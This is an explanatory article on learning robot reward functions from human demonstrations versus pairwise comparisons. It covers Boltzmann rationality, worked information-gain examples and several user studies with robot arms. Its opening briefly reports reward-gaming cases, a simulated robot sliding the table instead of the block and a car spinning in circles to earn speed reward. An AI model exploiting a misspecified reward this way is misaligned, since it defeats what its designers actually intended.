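# Demonstrations or pairwise comparisons: how ease of demonstrating shapes the results of reward-learning user studies

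## How does a machine learn a reward from demonstrations or from comparisons?

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does or says. The machine learns a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches the person's wishes. Planning software can then look for the behaviour with the highest score. Engineers can also write the rule by hand, but hand-written rules can go wrong in unexpected ways. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) mention a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the table instead, and a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and learned to spin in circles. Researchers are therefore interested in learning the rule from people, who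 can either show the machine what to do or pick the better of two behaviours.

### One arm, two ways of teaching it

In Palan and colleagues' test task, for example, a Fetch robot, a mobile machine with a seven-jointed arm, has to move its gripper to a target. It should keep the gripper low on the way, so as not to knock things over, and stay clear of a box.

One way to teach a robot a reward is to demonstrate the task by controlling the robot through a complete run. Palan and colleagues' participants teleoperated the robot, steering its gripper from a keyboard. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the same work, lists two alternatives, virtual reality and kinesthetic teaching, in which the person moves the arm by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from demonstrations,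 whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour.

The other way to teach the arm is by comparison, which many papers call a preference query. The software generates two runs, the robot performs both, and the person says which she prefers. She can do this without any skill at the keyboard, as long as she can see how the two runs differ.

Both methods use the same description of behaviour. A trajectory is one complete run, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. Its features are the measurable properties that might matter to someone. For the Fetch task these are the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the box. If Φ(ξ) stands for the list of features of trajectory ξ, the reward is a weighted sum:

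R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

The machine has to learn the weights w. Someone who worries about the box has a large positive weight on distance from it, and someone who wants the arm low has a negative weight on height. Researchers usually cap the length of w at 1, since doubling every weight would not change the ranking of trajectories. They also assume that the list of features is already correct when teaching starts. If the person also cares about motor noise and it is not on the list, teaching cannot add it to R.

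### Feedback as a noisy choice

People slip on the keys and misjudge what they see, so the machine needs a model of error. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both kinds of feedback as the same act. The person chooses one option from a set, and the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. This is the Boltzmann model. For a demonstration ξ_D, the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced:

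P(ξ_D | w) = exp(β_D w·Φ(ξ_D)) / Σ_ξ exp(β_D w·Φ(ξ))

For a comparison between ξ_1 and ξ_2 there are only two options:

P(ξ_1 | w) = exp(β_C w·Φ(ξ_1)) / [exp(β_C w·Φ(ξ_1)) + exp(β_C w·Φ(ξ_2))]

The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably a person's feedback follows their reward function. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. If one trajectory earns 1 unit more reward than the other, the model predicts that the person will pick it 52% of the time when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3.

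The name "rationality" is misleading because β_D depends on the controls and the person's practice and attention as well as her judgement. A sensible person with a bad joystick has a low β_D. This is why each formula has its own β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) criticize earlier work for mostly leaving β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixing it at a heuristic value. Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02 by default, and their standard comparison formula has no coefficient, so their default settings created a fifty-fold difference between the two coefficients.

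The denominator of the demonstration formula sums over every possible trajectory, which no computer can enumerate for a real robot arm. Many IRL methods approximate this sum, but the update in Palan and colleagues and in Bıyık and colleagues keeps only the numerator. Dropping the sum affects which weights are favored, because the sum depends on w. Without it, the update favors weights that give the demonstration a high reward, even if they give every other trajectory an equally high reward.

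The set of options is also a guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. For example, if the keyboard cannot produce a smooth curve, the formula still counts the person as having rejected smooth curves.

Comparisons avoid that problem because the researcher knows both options, but the formula for them is also open to dispute. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by how far it departs from the best decisions available, rather than by its summed reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the single β with one for each feature, arguing that people attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others.

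Some errors in demonstrations are systematic rather than random. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. No value of β corrects for this, because their demonstrations reflect their own driving habits more reliably than their wishes for the car.

### From feedback to belief

The machine does not settle on one w straight away. It keeps a belief, a probability for every candidate w, and in the simplest case all candidates start out equally likely. When feedback arrives, the software takes each candidate and asks how probable that feedback would be from a person with those weights. It multiplies the old belief by that probability and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

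P(w | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | w) P(w)

This is Bayes' rule, and the two formulas above give the term P(feedback | w), so demonstrations and comparisons can both update the same belief. The calculation assumes that each piece of feedback is independent of the earlier ones once w is fixed. A participant who grows bored or changes her mind halfway violates this assumption.

As a small example, suppose the features are average distance to the goal, height and distance from the box, in decimetres, and there are only two candidates, each with a belief of 0.5. The "low" candidate, w = (−0.6, −0.8, 0), rewards keeping the gripper low and near the goal, and gives no weight to distance from the box. The "clear" candidate, w = (−0.6, 0, 0.8), rewards keeping it near the goal and away from the box. In trajectory A the arm swings high over the box, and in trajectory B it slides past at low height.

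| Trajectory | Features | Reward under "low" | Reward under "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3, 3) | −3.6 | 1.2 |
| B | (2, 1, 2) | −2.0 | 0.4 |

The person picks B. With β_C at 1, someone with the "low" weights would pick B with probability exp(−2.0) / [exp(−2.0) + exp(−3.6)], or 0.83. Someone with the "clear" weights would pick B only by mistake, with probability 0.31. Multiplying each probability by 0.5 and rescaling gives a belief of 0.73 in "low" and 0.27 in "clear". If she sees the pair again and gives the same answer, the belief in "low" rises to 0.88. If the software had assumed a β_C of 0.1, the first answer would have raised the belief in "low" only to 0.53. With a β_C of 10, it would have raised it above 0.999.

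A and B have the same average distance from the goal, so her answer gives no evidence of how much she cares about reaching it. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a gridworld, a board of squares where an agent moves step by step and a rug is in the way. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but it doesn't show whether the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration of a clean path to the goal rules out more, because the rejected options include paths that miss the goal and paths that graze the rug. Many comparison methods try to learn more from each question by picking the pair with the highest information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward.

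### How studies keep score

Researchers have several ways of deciding whether a method worked. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. Ghosal and colleagues put it on a common scale:

regret = 1 − (R_learned − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

The three quantities are the scores, under the true reward, of the behaviour that is best according to the learned reward, of random behaviour, and of the truly best behaviour. If the best possible score is 10, random behaviour scores 2 and the learned behaviour scores 8, regret is 0.25. A robot that scores the same as random behaviour has a regret of 1.

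Cosine similarity compares the learned weights directly with the true ones. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Because the machine holds a belief over many candidates, Palan and colleagues average the similarity over that belief. The cosine between the two candidates in the example is 0.36, so if "low" is the true one, the average was 0.68 before the first answer and 0.83 after it.

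Both measures need the true w, which nobody can measure directly in a person. Researchers therefore simulate a person whose weights they chose, or tell real participants which preferences to teach. Merker and colleagues gave their participants four objectives for a robot arm carrying coffee and showed them three trajectories that scored well under the official reward. This lets researchers compute a score for each participant, but people may be teaching preferences they don't hold.

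Researchers can collect user ratings without knowing the true w. In Palan and colleagues' study, participants watched the trained robot and scored statements such as "The robot did what I wanted" from 1 to 7. They also rated how easy the training had been and whether they would use the system again.

Researchers usually measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's view of their own performance. The raw version averages the six ratings, and a lower score means less load. Researchers often adapt the questionnaire. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), for example, uses five items on a 1–7 scale. Scores are therefore hard to compare across studies, but they can be informative within one. The workload of demonstrating depends a lot on what the person has to hold. In *DexDirect* (2026),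 the overall score was 2.01 for people who demonstrated by moving the arm by hand, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two teleoperation systems, TeleDex and AnyTeleop.

Cosine similarity and regret can give different pictures of the same learned weights. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) show in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* that quite different weights can lead to the same best path, while a small error in the weights can lead to a bad one. When they drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car, the errors in the weights spread out evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clumps. For the Fetch arm, a wrong weight on the box may make no difference while the box stands in a far corner, but may ruin the run once it stands beside the target. Cosine similarity would be the same in both scenes. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, assuming too low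 a β increased the squared error in the weights but left regret about where it was with the correct value. Regret seems the better guide to what a user will get, since users experience the robot's behaviour and never see w. The choice of measure can also shape the teaching, as *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes a method that learns a reward to match the true one on whichever measure the researcher chooses.

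People may not prefer the method that learns the reward best. In Merker and colleagues' study, 12 people answered comparisons under four conditions. Giving the robot a better starting belief greatly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001) but made no detectable difference to workload (p = 0.985). Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly, though the condition with the better belief but no explanation of the questions ranked last on average.

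Different measures of workload can also give different results. Merker and colleagues evaluated comparisons with explanations against kinesthetic demonstrations by a separate group of 12 from their earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). Physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations, but the difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, could be due to chance (p = 0.205). Readers would get quite a different impression depending on which of the two measures a paper reported, so it is safer to report several together. *CRED* (2026), a user study of comparison methods, reports the accuracy of the learned reward, NASA-TLX and ease of choosing.

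Two people may want exactly the same thing from the Fetch arm but differ in how well they can steer it. One traces a clean path at the first attempt, while the other overshoots, corrects, and clips the box. They have the same w and may answer comparisons equally well, but the first person's β_D is much higher. Ghosal and colleagues argue that β should depend on the task and the interface, and find that comparisons can become the more informative kind of feedback when β is low. If that holds for real people with real controls, then which method does better depends partly on who is steering and which controls they use.

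## Why would awkward controls favour comparisons?

Ghosal and colleagues found in simulation that demonstrations carry more information than comparisons only when the people giving them are fairly reliable. Demonstrations can carry more because a person who demonstrates a task chooses one run over thousands of others, while a person who answers a comparison chooses it over only one.

Their explanation is that when β is low, a demonstration usually ends up as an uninformative run, one that people with quite different wishes would be about equally likely to produce. Most runs in a large set are like this. A comparison has only two options and the software chooses both, so it can pick two runs that people with different wishes would rank in opposite orders. Even an unreliable answer then shifts the software's belief a little.

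The simulation used a 10-by-10 gridworld with tiles in four colours. Each reward gave every colour a value, and the learner considered 1,000 candidate rewards. For each β, Ghosal and colleagues looked for the most informative starting square for a demonstration and the most informative pair of trajectories to compare, using the same β for both types of feedback. Comparisons had the higher information gain at low β, and demonstrations did at high β. These gains are per answer and don't account for the time and effort each answer takes.

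Moves in this gridworld sometimes have unintended results, so a demonstrator cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance. Ghosal and colleagues therefore modelled a demonstration as a series of noisy choices between actions, rather than a single choice among trajectories.

The result conflicts with the common rule of thumb of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues had found support for that order in gridworlds, where demonstrations removed the most uncertainty early on and comparisons did better later. But they treated each piece of feedback as a hard constraint, equivalent to an infinite β, so a single piece permanently ruled out every reward inconsistent with it. Their finding therefore applies to people who make no errors, and is a poor guide when a bad joystick causes them.

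### A model with forty options

Ghosal and colleagues' appendix includes a model small enough to work through by hand. In the model, a person cares about exactly one of N "directions" and wants either more or less of it. For the Fetch arm, one direction could be the gripper's height and another its distance from the box. Each direction has two extreme options, such as carrying the gripper as low or as high as possible, and 2K conservative ones, such as carrying it slightly low or slightly high.

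An extreme option earns a reward of R1 if it matches what the person wants and −R1 if it is the opposite. A conservative option earns R2 or −R2 in the same way. Any option in a direction the person doesn't care about earns a small reward, R3.

This example uses N = 2, K = 9, R1 = 1, R2 = 0.2 and R3 = 0.1, which are illustrative values, not data from people. They give 40 options, only four of them extreme. They also give four candidate rewards, so the learner starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

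Suppose the person wants the gripper low and demonstrates with a β of 1. Under the Boltzmann model, each option gets a weight of exp(β × reward):

- the lowest path: e¹ = 2.72
- the highest path: e⁻¹ = 0.37
- nine slightly low paths: 9 × e^0.2 = 10.99
- nine slightly high paths: 9 × e^−0.2 = 7.37
- twenty paths that differ only in distance from the box: 20 × e^0.1 = 22.10

The weights add up to 43.55, so she demonstrates the path she most wants only 6% of the time. She demonstrates one of the four extreme paths 12% of the time. An extreme path gives the learner 0.295 bits of information and a conservative one 0.015 bits, so the expected gain is 0.12 × 0.295 + 0.88 × 0.015, or about 0.05 bits.

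For the comparison, the software shows her the two extremes of one direction. If she cares about that direction, she picks the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−2β), which is 0.88 when β is 1. If she cares about the other direction, her answer is a coin toss. The expected gain is

(1/N) × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

which comes to 0.24 bits, nearly five times as much as the demonstration.

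| β for both types | Chance of an extreme demonstration | Gain from a demonstration (bits) | Gain from a comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 73% | 1.39 | 0.50 |

The two gains are equal at a β of about 2.9. When β is 1, an extreme demonstration gives more information than a comparison (0.295 bits against 0.24), but demonstrations give less on average because few of them are extreme. As β rises, the gain from a comparison levels off at half a bit because half of the comparisons test the wrong direction, while the gain from a demonstration keeps rising towards the full 2 bits.

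The crossover value of 2.9 depends on the three rewards chosen. Doubling them all would halve it, since β always multiplies a reward. In Ghosal and colleagues' plot of the model, the crossover comes near 1.

### When only the steering gets worse

An awkward controller should lower β_D but not affect β_C. Suppose a person has a β_C of 5 when answering comparisons and, with good controls, a β_D of 5 when demonstrating. Each demonstration then gives 1.39 bits and each comparison gives 0.50. If an awkward joystick lowers her β_D to 1, each demonstration gives only 0.05 bits, while each comparison still gives 0.50. Demonstrations go from being almost three times as informative as comparisons to a tenth as informative.

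In this model, the quality of the steering affects the information gained far more than the quality of the answers does. Raising β from 2 to 5 adds 0.06 bits to a comparison and 1.18 bits to a demonstration. A demonstration needs a β_D of about 3 to be as informative as a comparison answered at a β_C of 5. Comparisons can also be hard to answer, which would lower β_C, but a moderate drop would lose little information.

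### Trusting a bad demonstration

All these gains assume that the learner's value of β is correct. If that value is too high, the learner also gives the feedback too much weight. Suppose the learner in the forty-option model assumes a β_D of 5 for the person whose joystick has lowered hers to 1. Its expected gain is 1.39 bits from a demonstration and 0.50 from a comparison, so it requests a demonstration. If she produces a slightly high path by accident, the learner treats this as strong evidence that she wants the gripper high. On average, the log probability it assigns to her true reward falls by 0.35 bits, which is worse than if it had ignored her demonstration.

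Underestimating β_D does much less harm than overestimating it. If her β_D is 5 but the learner assumes 1, the learner gains 0.76 bits on average instead of 1.39.

Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this asymmetry. One is that a higher assumed β makes the learner more confident. When β is 0, the learner's belief doesn't change, and as β goes to infinity, the learner keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was the best available. If her choice was not the best under the true reward, the learner rules out that reward.

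Another proposition shows how quickly this happens. If her choice earns less than the best option, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β × shortfall), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. For a shortfall of 1 unit, this limit is 37% when the assumed β is 1 and 0.7% when it is 5.

The remaining proposition is meant to show that a low estimate of β is harmless with a perfect teacher. It states that if the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the learner assumes. But the proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim can fail when the denominator is included.

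The Fetch trajectories A and B have features (2, 3, 3) and (2, 1, 2). A perfectly reliable person with the "clear" weights picks A, which she values at 1.2, over B, which she values at 0.4. Candidate weights of (0, 0.8, 0.6), which reward height as well as clearance, give A a value of 4.2 and B a value of 2.0. These weights fit her answer better than her own do at any finite β above 0. A low assumed β still keeps such mistakes small, because it keeps every update small.

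The simulations support the practical advice better than this proof does. Ghosal and colleagues compared a learner that always assumed a β of 1 with one that fitted β to the person. To fit β, they had the simulated person give feedback five times on each of four rewards that the learner already knew, then chose the β that made this feedback most probable. Fitting gave clearly lower regret when the person was much noisier than the default assumed, but not when the person was more reliable.

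*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different learning method. Its test paired simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to expert, with learners that assumed each of those four values, over 30 random seeds. Slightly underestimating β appeared to be better than overestimating it. The underestimate has to be slight because a learner that assumes a β of 0 learns nothing.

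A wrong β can also lead the learner to request the wrong type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues separated this effect from misinterpretation by giving the learner the correct β for choosing its questions, for interpreting the answers, for both or for neither. In one simulation, the person had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, while the learner's default was 1 for every feedback type. Using the correct β to choose questions mattered a great deal because it directed the learner to comparisons. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable type, with a β of 1, but the learner assumed 10. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, and the harm came from treating them as more reliable than they were.

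### How good do the questions have to be?

The advantage of comparisons depends on which pairs the learner asks about. In the forty-option model, a comparison between two slightly low paths yields no information, since everyone is indifferent between them. A comparison between a slightly low and a slightly high path yields 0.014 bits when β is 1, less than the 0.05 bits from a shaky demonstration. A learner that picks its pairs carelessly could therefore learn less from comparisons than from demonstrations, even when the controls are terrible.

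Ghosal and colleagues only analyse pairs from a single direction, and note that the best comparison might gain more. For example, pairing the lowest path with the path furthest from the box gives the learner information whichever direction the person cares about. This comparison gains 0.72 bits when β is 3 and 0.94 when β is 5, and it moves the crossover from 2.9 to about 3.7.

The advantage of comparisons shrinks, and can reverse, as the number of directions grows. With one direction, a comparison always provides more information than a demonstration in this model. With two directions and a β of 3, the better question provides 0.72 bits and a demonstration 0.52. With ten directions, the same kind of question provides 0.14 bits and a demonstration 0.18, because most questions concern things the person doesn't care about, whereas a good demonstration reveals which direction matters without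 the learner having to guess it. A perfect demonstration would identify one of the twenty candidates, providing 4.3 bits, while the answer to a two-way question can provide at most 1.

The model probably exaggerates this effect for real tasks. In the model, a person cares about only one thing, while most people would give some weight to height, clearance and progress towards the goal. A single comparison can then give information about several weights.

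The number of conservative options matters even more. With one conservative option on each side instead of nine, the crossover drops from 2.9 to about 1.5. The nine options have such a large effect because the Boltzmann model counts each of them separately. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the model partly from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding an option never changes the odds between two others. Adding several near-copies of one path therefore lowers the probability of every other path.

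People don't seem to choose as the Boltzmann model predicts. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a path around an obstacle in the middle of a grid, shown in a web browser. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of only 37 people saw two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did, a significant difference (p < 0.05). People appeared to treat the similar paths as roughly one option. If they do the same when demonstrating, nine cautious paths should count as far fewer than nine options, and demonstrations would overtake comparisons at a lower β.

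However, these participants chose among paths that were already drawn and did not have to steer. Someone whose joystick slips may well end up on one of nine neighbouring paths more often than on a path that stands alone. Counting paths separately could therefore be a reasonable way to model steering errors, even if it models judgement badly.

### Errors that are not random

Besides adding noise, awkward controls can make some runs impossible. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) argue this in *I Know What You Meant* with the example of a person who uses a joystick to teach an assistive arm to carry coffee. She wants the cup upright, but the best run she can manage with the joystick spills three quarters of the coffee. The robot compares her run with every run the arm could physically perform, and most of those spill less. If it is deciding between "keep the cup upright" and "spill the coffee", it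 concludes at any β above 0 that she wants the coffee spilled, and a lower β only makes it less sure.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove a result for this situation similar to the one about β. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates what the person can demonstrate becomes certain of the wrong reward, and a robot that underestimates it learns nothing. The proofs assume that she always picks the best run she is capable of. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend comparing her run only with similar or simpler ones, such as noisy versions of it. Her run spills less than those runs, so the robot can infer that she was trying to keep the cup upright. They report that this method recovered people's objectives better than existing methods, both in simulation and in a user study.

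In a comparison, the software can show the user a run with the cup upright, and she can choose it even though she could never have steered it herself. This seems a stronger argument for comparisons than the one about noise, because averaging over more demonstrations would reduce the effect of random slips but would not enable her to demonstrate an upright run.

People also plan badly in systematic ways. Ghosal and colleagues simulated several of these biases and tested whether fitting β would compensate for them, even though the Boltzmann model no longer matched how the demonstrators behaved. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness, which means giving too little weight to later rewards, and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. For demonstrators with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact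 biases.

Fitting did not help with optimism, where a person overestimates the chance that her moves will turn out well. The best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over to a new one. When the optimism or pessimism was strong, no candidate reward reproduced the behaviour well. The method also failed when short-sightedness was very strong, because the Boltzmann model could match the behaviour about equally well under every reward.

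The failure with optimism suggests that lowering β may not be a good way to handle bad controls. A person who expects the joystick to respond better than it does is wrong about what her moves will do, and optimism in the simulation is a similar kind of error. Ghosal and colleagues point out that such errors should affect demonstrations, which require planning, but not comparisons between finished runs.

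Comparisons have their own biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted answers to comparisons. Even when the learner modelled this bias, it recovered the reward over a narrower range of short-sightedness than it did with demonstrations. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a consistent bias can also end up in the reward learned from people's comparisons between language model outputs, because the usual formula treats departures from the reward as random noise. It proposes adjusting β so that less trustworthy answers have less influence.

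Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of biases and found that treating them as merely noisy could be worse than making no inference at all. Their noisy model fixed β at 10, so some of the error may have come from overestimating β, and fitting it might have helped. They also found that modelling the right type of bias often made inference much better, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

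Chan and colleagues' other main result is that better demonstrations are not always more informative. In a simulated merging task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever of four rewards she had, so her driving revealed less than 0.01 of the 2 bits needed to identify her reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Her driving revealed about 1 bit to a learner that knew how far ahead she planned. In the forty-option model, every reward has its own best option, so a perfect demonstrator always reveals her reward. On a real road, people who want different things may all have good reason to drive the same way. A learner could then distinguish between them by using a comparison that includes the off-road manoeuvre, but not from skilled demonstrations.

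## Which worked better when people taught robot arms?

In Palan and colleagues' user study, 15 people taught the Fetch arm in two ways, and most preferred the system that relied mainly on comparisons over the one that learned only from demonstrations. They steered the arm with a keyboard, which many found difficult. That difficulty may explain why they preferred comparisons, but so could other differences between the two systems.

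### How DemPref works

The preferred system, DemPref, learns first from a demonstration and then from comparisons. Palan and colleagues reasoned that a demonstration is more informative than a comparison but less accurate, so the learner should use it early, when a rough estimate of the reward is enough. DemPref turns the demonstration into a probability distribution over the reward weights and starts the comparisons from that, instead of from the uniform distribution that comparison methods usually use.

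The software then searches for two trajectories to show the person. It scores each pair by "volume removal", the share of the total belief that an answer would eliminate before rescaling. Because the person hasn't answered yet, the score uses the answer that would eliminate less. The software shows the pair with the highest score, updates the belief based on the answer and searches again.

In the earlier Fetch example, trajectory B's reward is 1.6 higher than A's under the "low" weights, and A's is 0.8 higher than B's under the "clear" weights. Each set of weights starts with a belief of 0.5. Palan and colleagues simplify the choice formula so that the better trajectory has a probability of 1 and the worse one has exp(−gap in reward). If the person picks A, the belief in "low" shrinks to 20% of its size and the belief in "clear" stays the same, so the total belief falls by 40%. If the person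 picks B, the belief in "clear" shrinks to 45% of its size and the total falls by 28%. The pair's score is the smaller reduction, 28%.

Palan and colleagues also describe an extension in which the person ranks their own demonstration alongside two generated runs, and the top-ranked one goes into the next round. They left this extension out of the user study, so participants compared only runs that the software had generated.

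### The Fetch study

Each participant trained the robot with both systems. The IRL system learned from five demonstrations, and DemPref learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues varied which system came first so that keyboard practice would not consistently help either. Six of the 15 participants had experience in robotics, but none had used this setup before. Everyone had some time to get used to the keyboard, and all had the same goal, which covered the three features in the robot's reward.

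Palan and colleagues then used each learned reward to train the robot in simulation, and the real Fetch performed three runs for each system while the participant watched. They changed the layout between training and testing to catch any reward that worked only in the layout where the person had taught it.

Participants favoured DemPref when asked which robot had done the task better and which system they would rather use for a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both). The study used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives this p-value when 15 people split 12 to 3. If participants simply picked a system, then 12 of the 15 probably chose DemPref on each question. An exact test on that split gives a p-value of 0.035, which is a little weaker but still significant.

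Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about the keyboard, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". DemPref also had an annoying delay: the software took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, or more than 11 minutes for 15 comparisons. It couldn't prepare them in advance because each one depended on the previous answers. One participant also found it hard to work out what to compare and wanted the robot to point out, for example, which run avoided the collision better.

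A blog post about the study by the Stanford AI Lab adds a participant's remark that the IRL system took less time overall. It also describes a demonstration by someone with extensive experience of controlling robots. His run was choppy and stopped short of the target. If an experienced operator had this much trouble, the problem was probably not just a lack of practice. (The post describes the controller as a joystick, while the paper says it was a keyboard.)

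The study did not measure how accurately either system learned the reward from people. Its results are ratings and choices by participants who had just trained both robots. A participant who had struggled with the keyboard for several minutes might have judged the resulting robot more harshly or felt more attached to it.

### Was the keyboard to blame?

Participants demonstrated the task under both systems, so the study cannot show how comparisons alone would have done. It shows that one demonstration with 15 comparisons beat five demonstrations. That one demonstration may have been essential to DemPref's success, since it narrowed the software's search.

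Palan and colleagues chose these amounts of feedback so that a simulated agent would learn about equally well from either system. In their simulations an optimizer produces the demonstrations, so difficulty with the keyboard can't affect them. If the two systems performed equally well with the optimizer but not with people, something about people's feedback may have made the difference, and poor steering is an obvious candidate. However, the simulations measured learning by how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, which is a poor guide to how participants would judge the robot's behaviour in a new layout.

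The way the IRL robot failed also raises doubts about the steering explanation. In many cases, it made no attempt to reach the target. Palan and colleagues found that IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding the box. In one of the two test layouts, the box stood closer to the robot than it had in training, so the robot lost more reward by approaching the box than it gained by reaching the target.

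A learned reward can work in one layout and fail in another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the reward subtracts 0.4 for each decimetre between the gripper and the target and adds 0.9 for each decimetre between the gripper and the box. In training, reaching for the target brings the gripper 4 decimetres closer to the target and 1 decimetre closer to the box. The robot gains 1.6 and loses 0.9, so it reaches. In the test layout, the same movement brings the gripper 2 decimetres closer to the box. The robot would gain 1.6 and lose 1.8, so it stays where it is.

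Palan and colleagues call this overfitting to the training layout, and expect IRL to overcome it with better features and more varied training. The Stanford AI Lab post instead attributes the behaviour to the participant's low-quality demonstrations.

Both explanations could be right. A person who doesn't trust her steering may swing wide of the box to be safe, and may stop before she reaches the target. The learner would then infer that she cares a lot about avoiding the box and little about reaching the target. But an excellent demonstrator could cause the same failure if the training layout left plenty of room around the box, because her demonstrations would never show how much clearance she would give up to reach the target. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking skilled operators to demonstrate in the same single layout, or ordinary participants to demonstrate in several.

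The missing denominator in Palan and colleagues' update for demonstrations may also have contributed, since their IRL system presumably used the same update. Suppose every possible path in the training layout averages 2 decimetres from the target and 3 from the box, and the paths differ only in height, which can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 decimetres. The person demonstrates the lowest path. With a β_D of 1, the full formula gives this choice a probability of 57% under the "low" weights and 25% under the "clear" weights, so belief in "low" correctly rises from 0.5 to 0.70.

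The shortened update uses only the reward of the path she demonstrated, which is −2.0 under "low" and 1.2 under "clear". It therefore assigns a belief of 0.96 to "clear", even though all four paths were equally far from the box and she chose the lowest. More demonstrations like this one would push the belief further toward "clear". A comparison between two of these paths would avoid this error because their distance from the box is the same and cancels out.

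How much this mattered on the real robot depends on how the software scaled its features. But it could produce the same fault that Palan and colleagues found, even if the person steered well, and it would affect a system with five demonstrations more than one with a single demonstration. In their simulations of the Fetch task, learning was also slower with three starting demonstrations than with one. They attributed this to the low quality of demonstrations on the arm, although no person had steered it.

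DemPref's comparisons used the same training layout as the demonstrations, yet the box caused it much less trouble. One possible reason is that the software can show a run that passes close to the box and reaches the target beside one that stays well clear of the box but never reaches the target. By choosing the first, the person tells the robot how to trade off keeping its distance from the box against reaching the target. Someone giving a demonstration in a layout with plenty of room would have little reason to pass close to the box. A better controller would not remove this advantage, because it comes from the range of behaviour the software can show. Palan and colleagues suggest that comparison methods may cope better with poor features and a lack of variety in training, but they leave a rigorous test to later work.

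The Stanford thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) claims more generally that human demonstrations are often suboptimal, partly because teleoperation is difficult, and that comparative feedback makes it possible to outperform standard IRL from demonstrations alone. The thesis covers comparisons used "instead of (or in addition to)" demonstrations, but the Fetch study supports only the claim about using them in addition.

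### When people move the arm by hand

If the keyboard was the main problem, demonstrations should do better when people can move the arm by hand. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the earlier of the two studies by Merker, Walker and Bobu, 12 people did this with a real Franka arm carrying a mug. They had to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person.

The study was about people overlooking parts of a task while demonstrating it. Someone concentrating on keeping the mug upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't determine from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't mind how close the mug gets to the laptop or wasn't thinking about it. The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person what they are and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind.

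Each participant taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for more demonstrations without guidance. In another, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far, so people could see its mistakes. In the third, it named the neglected feature, which was the laptop in one task and the person in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task in each condition, and the software added them to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations.

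The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward among the test trajectories. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021. Unguided demonstrations made it worse by 0.018, and demonstrations given after watching the robot made it worse by 0.016. The advantage of naming the feature was significant (p < 0.001), but the effects are small.

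Much of the advantage came from the software rather than the participants. When the robot had named a feature, the software treated the new demonstrations as strong evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the others. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

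The explanation did change what people did, though. They overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named, and their runs varied more on the other features. After watching the robot perform the task, they often misjudged which feature it had got wrong.

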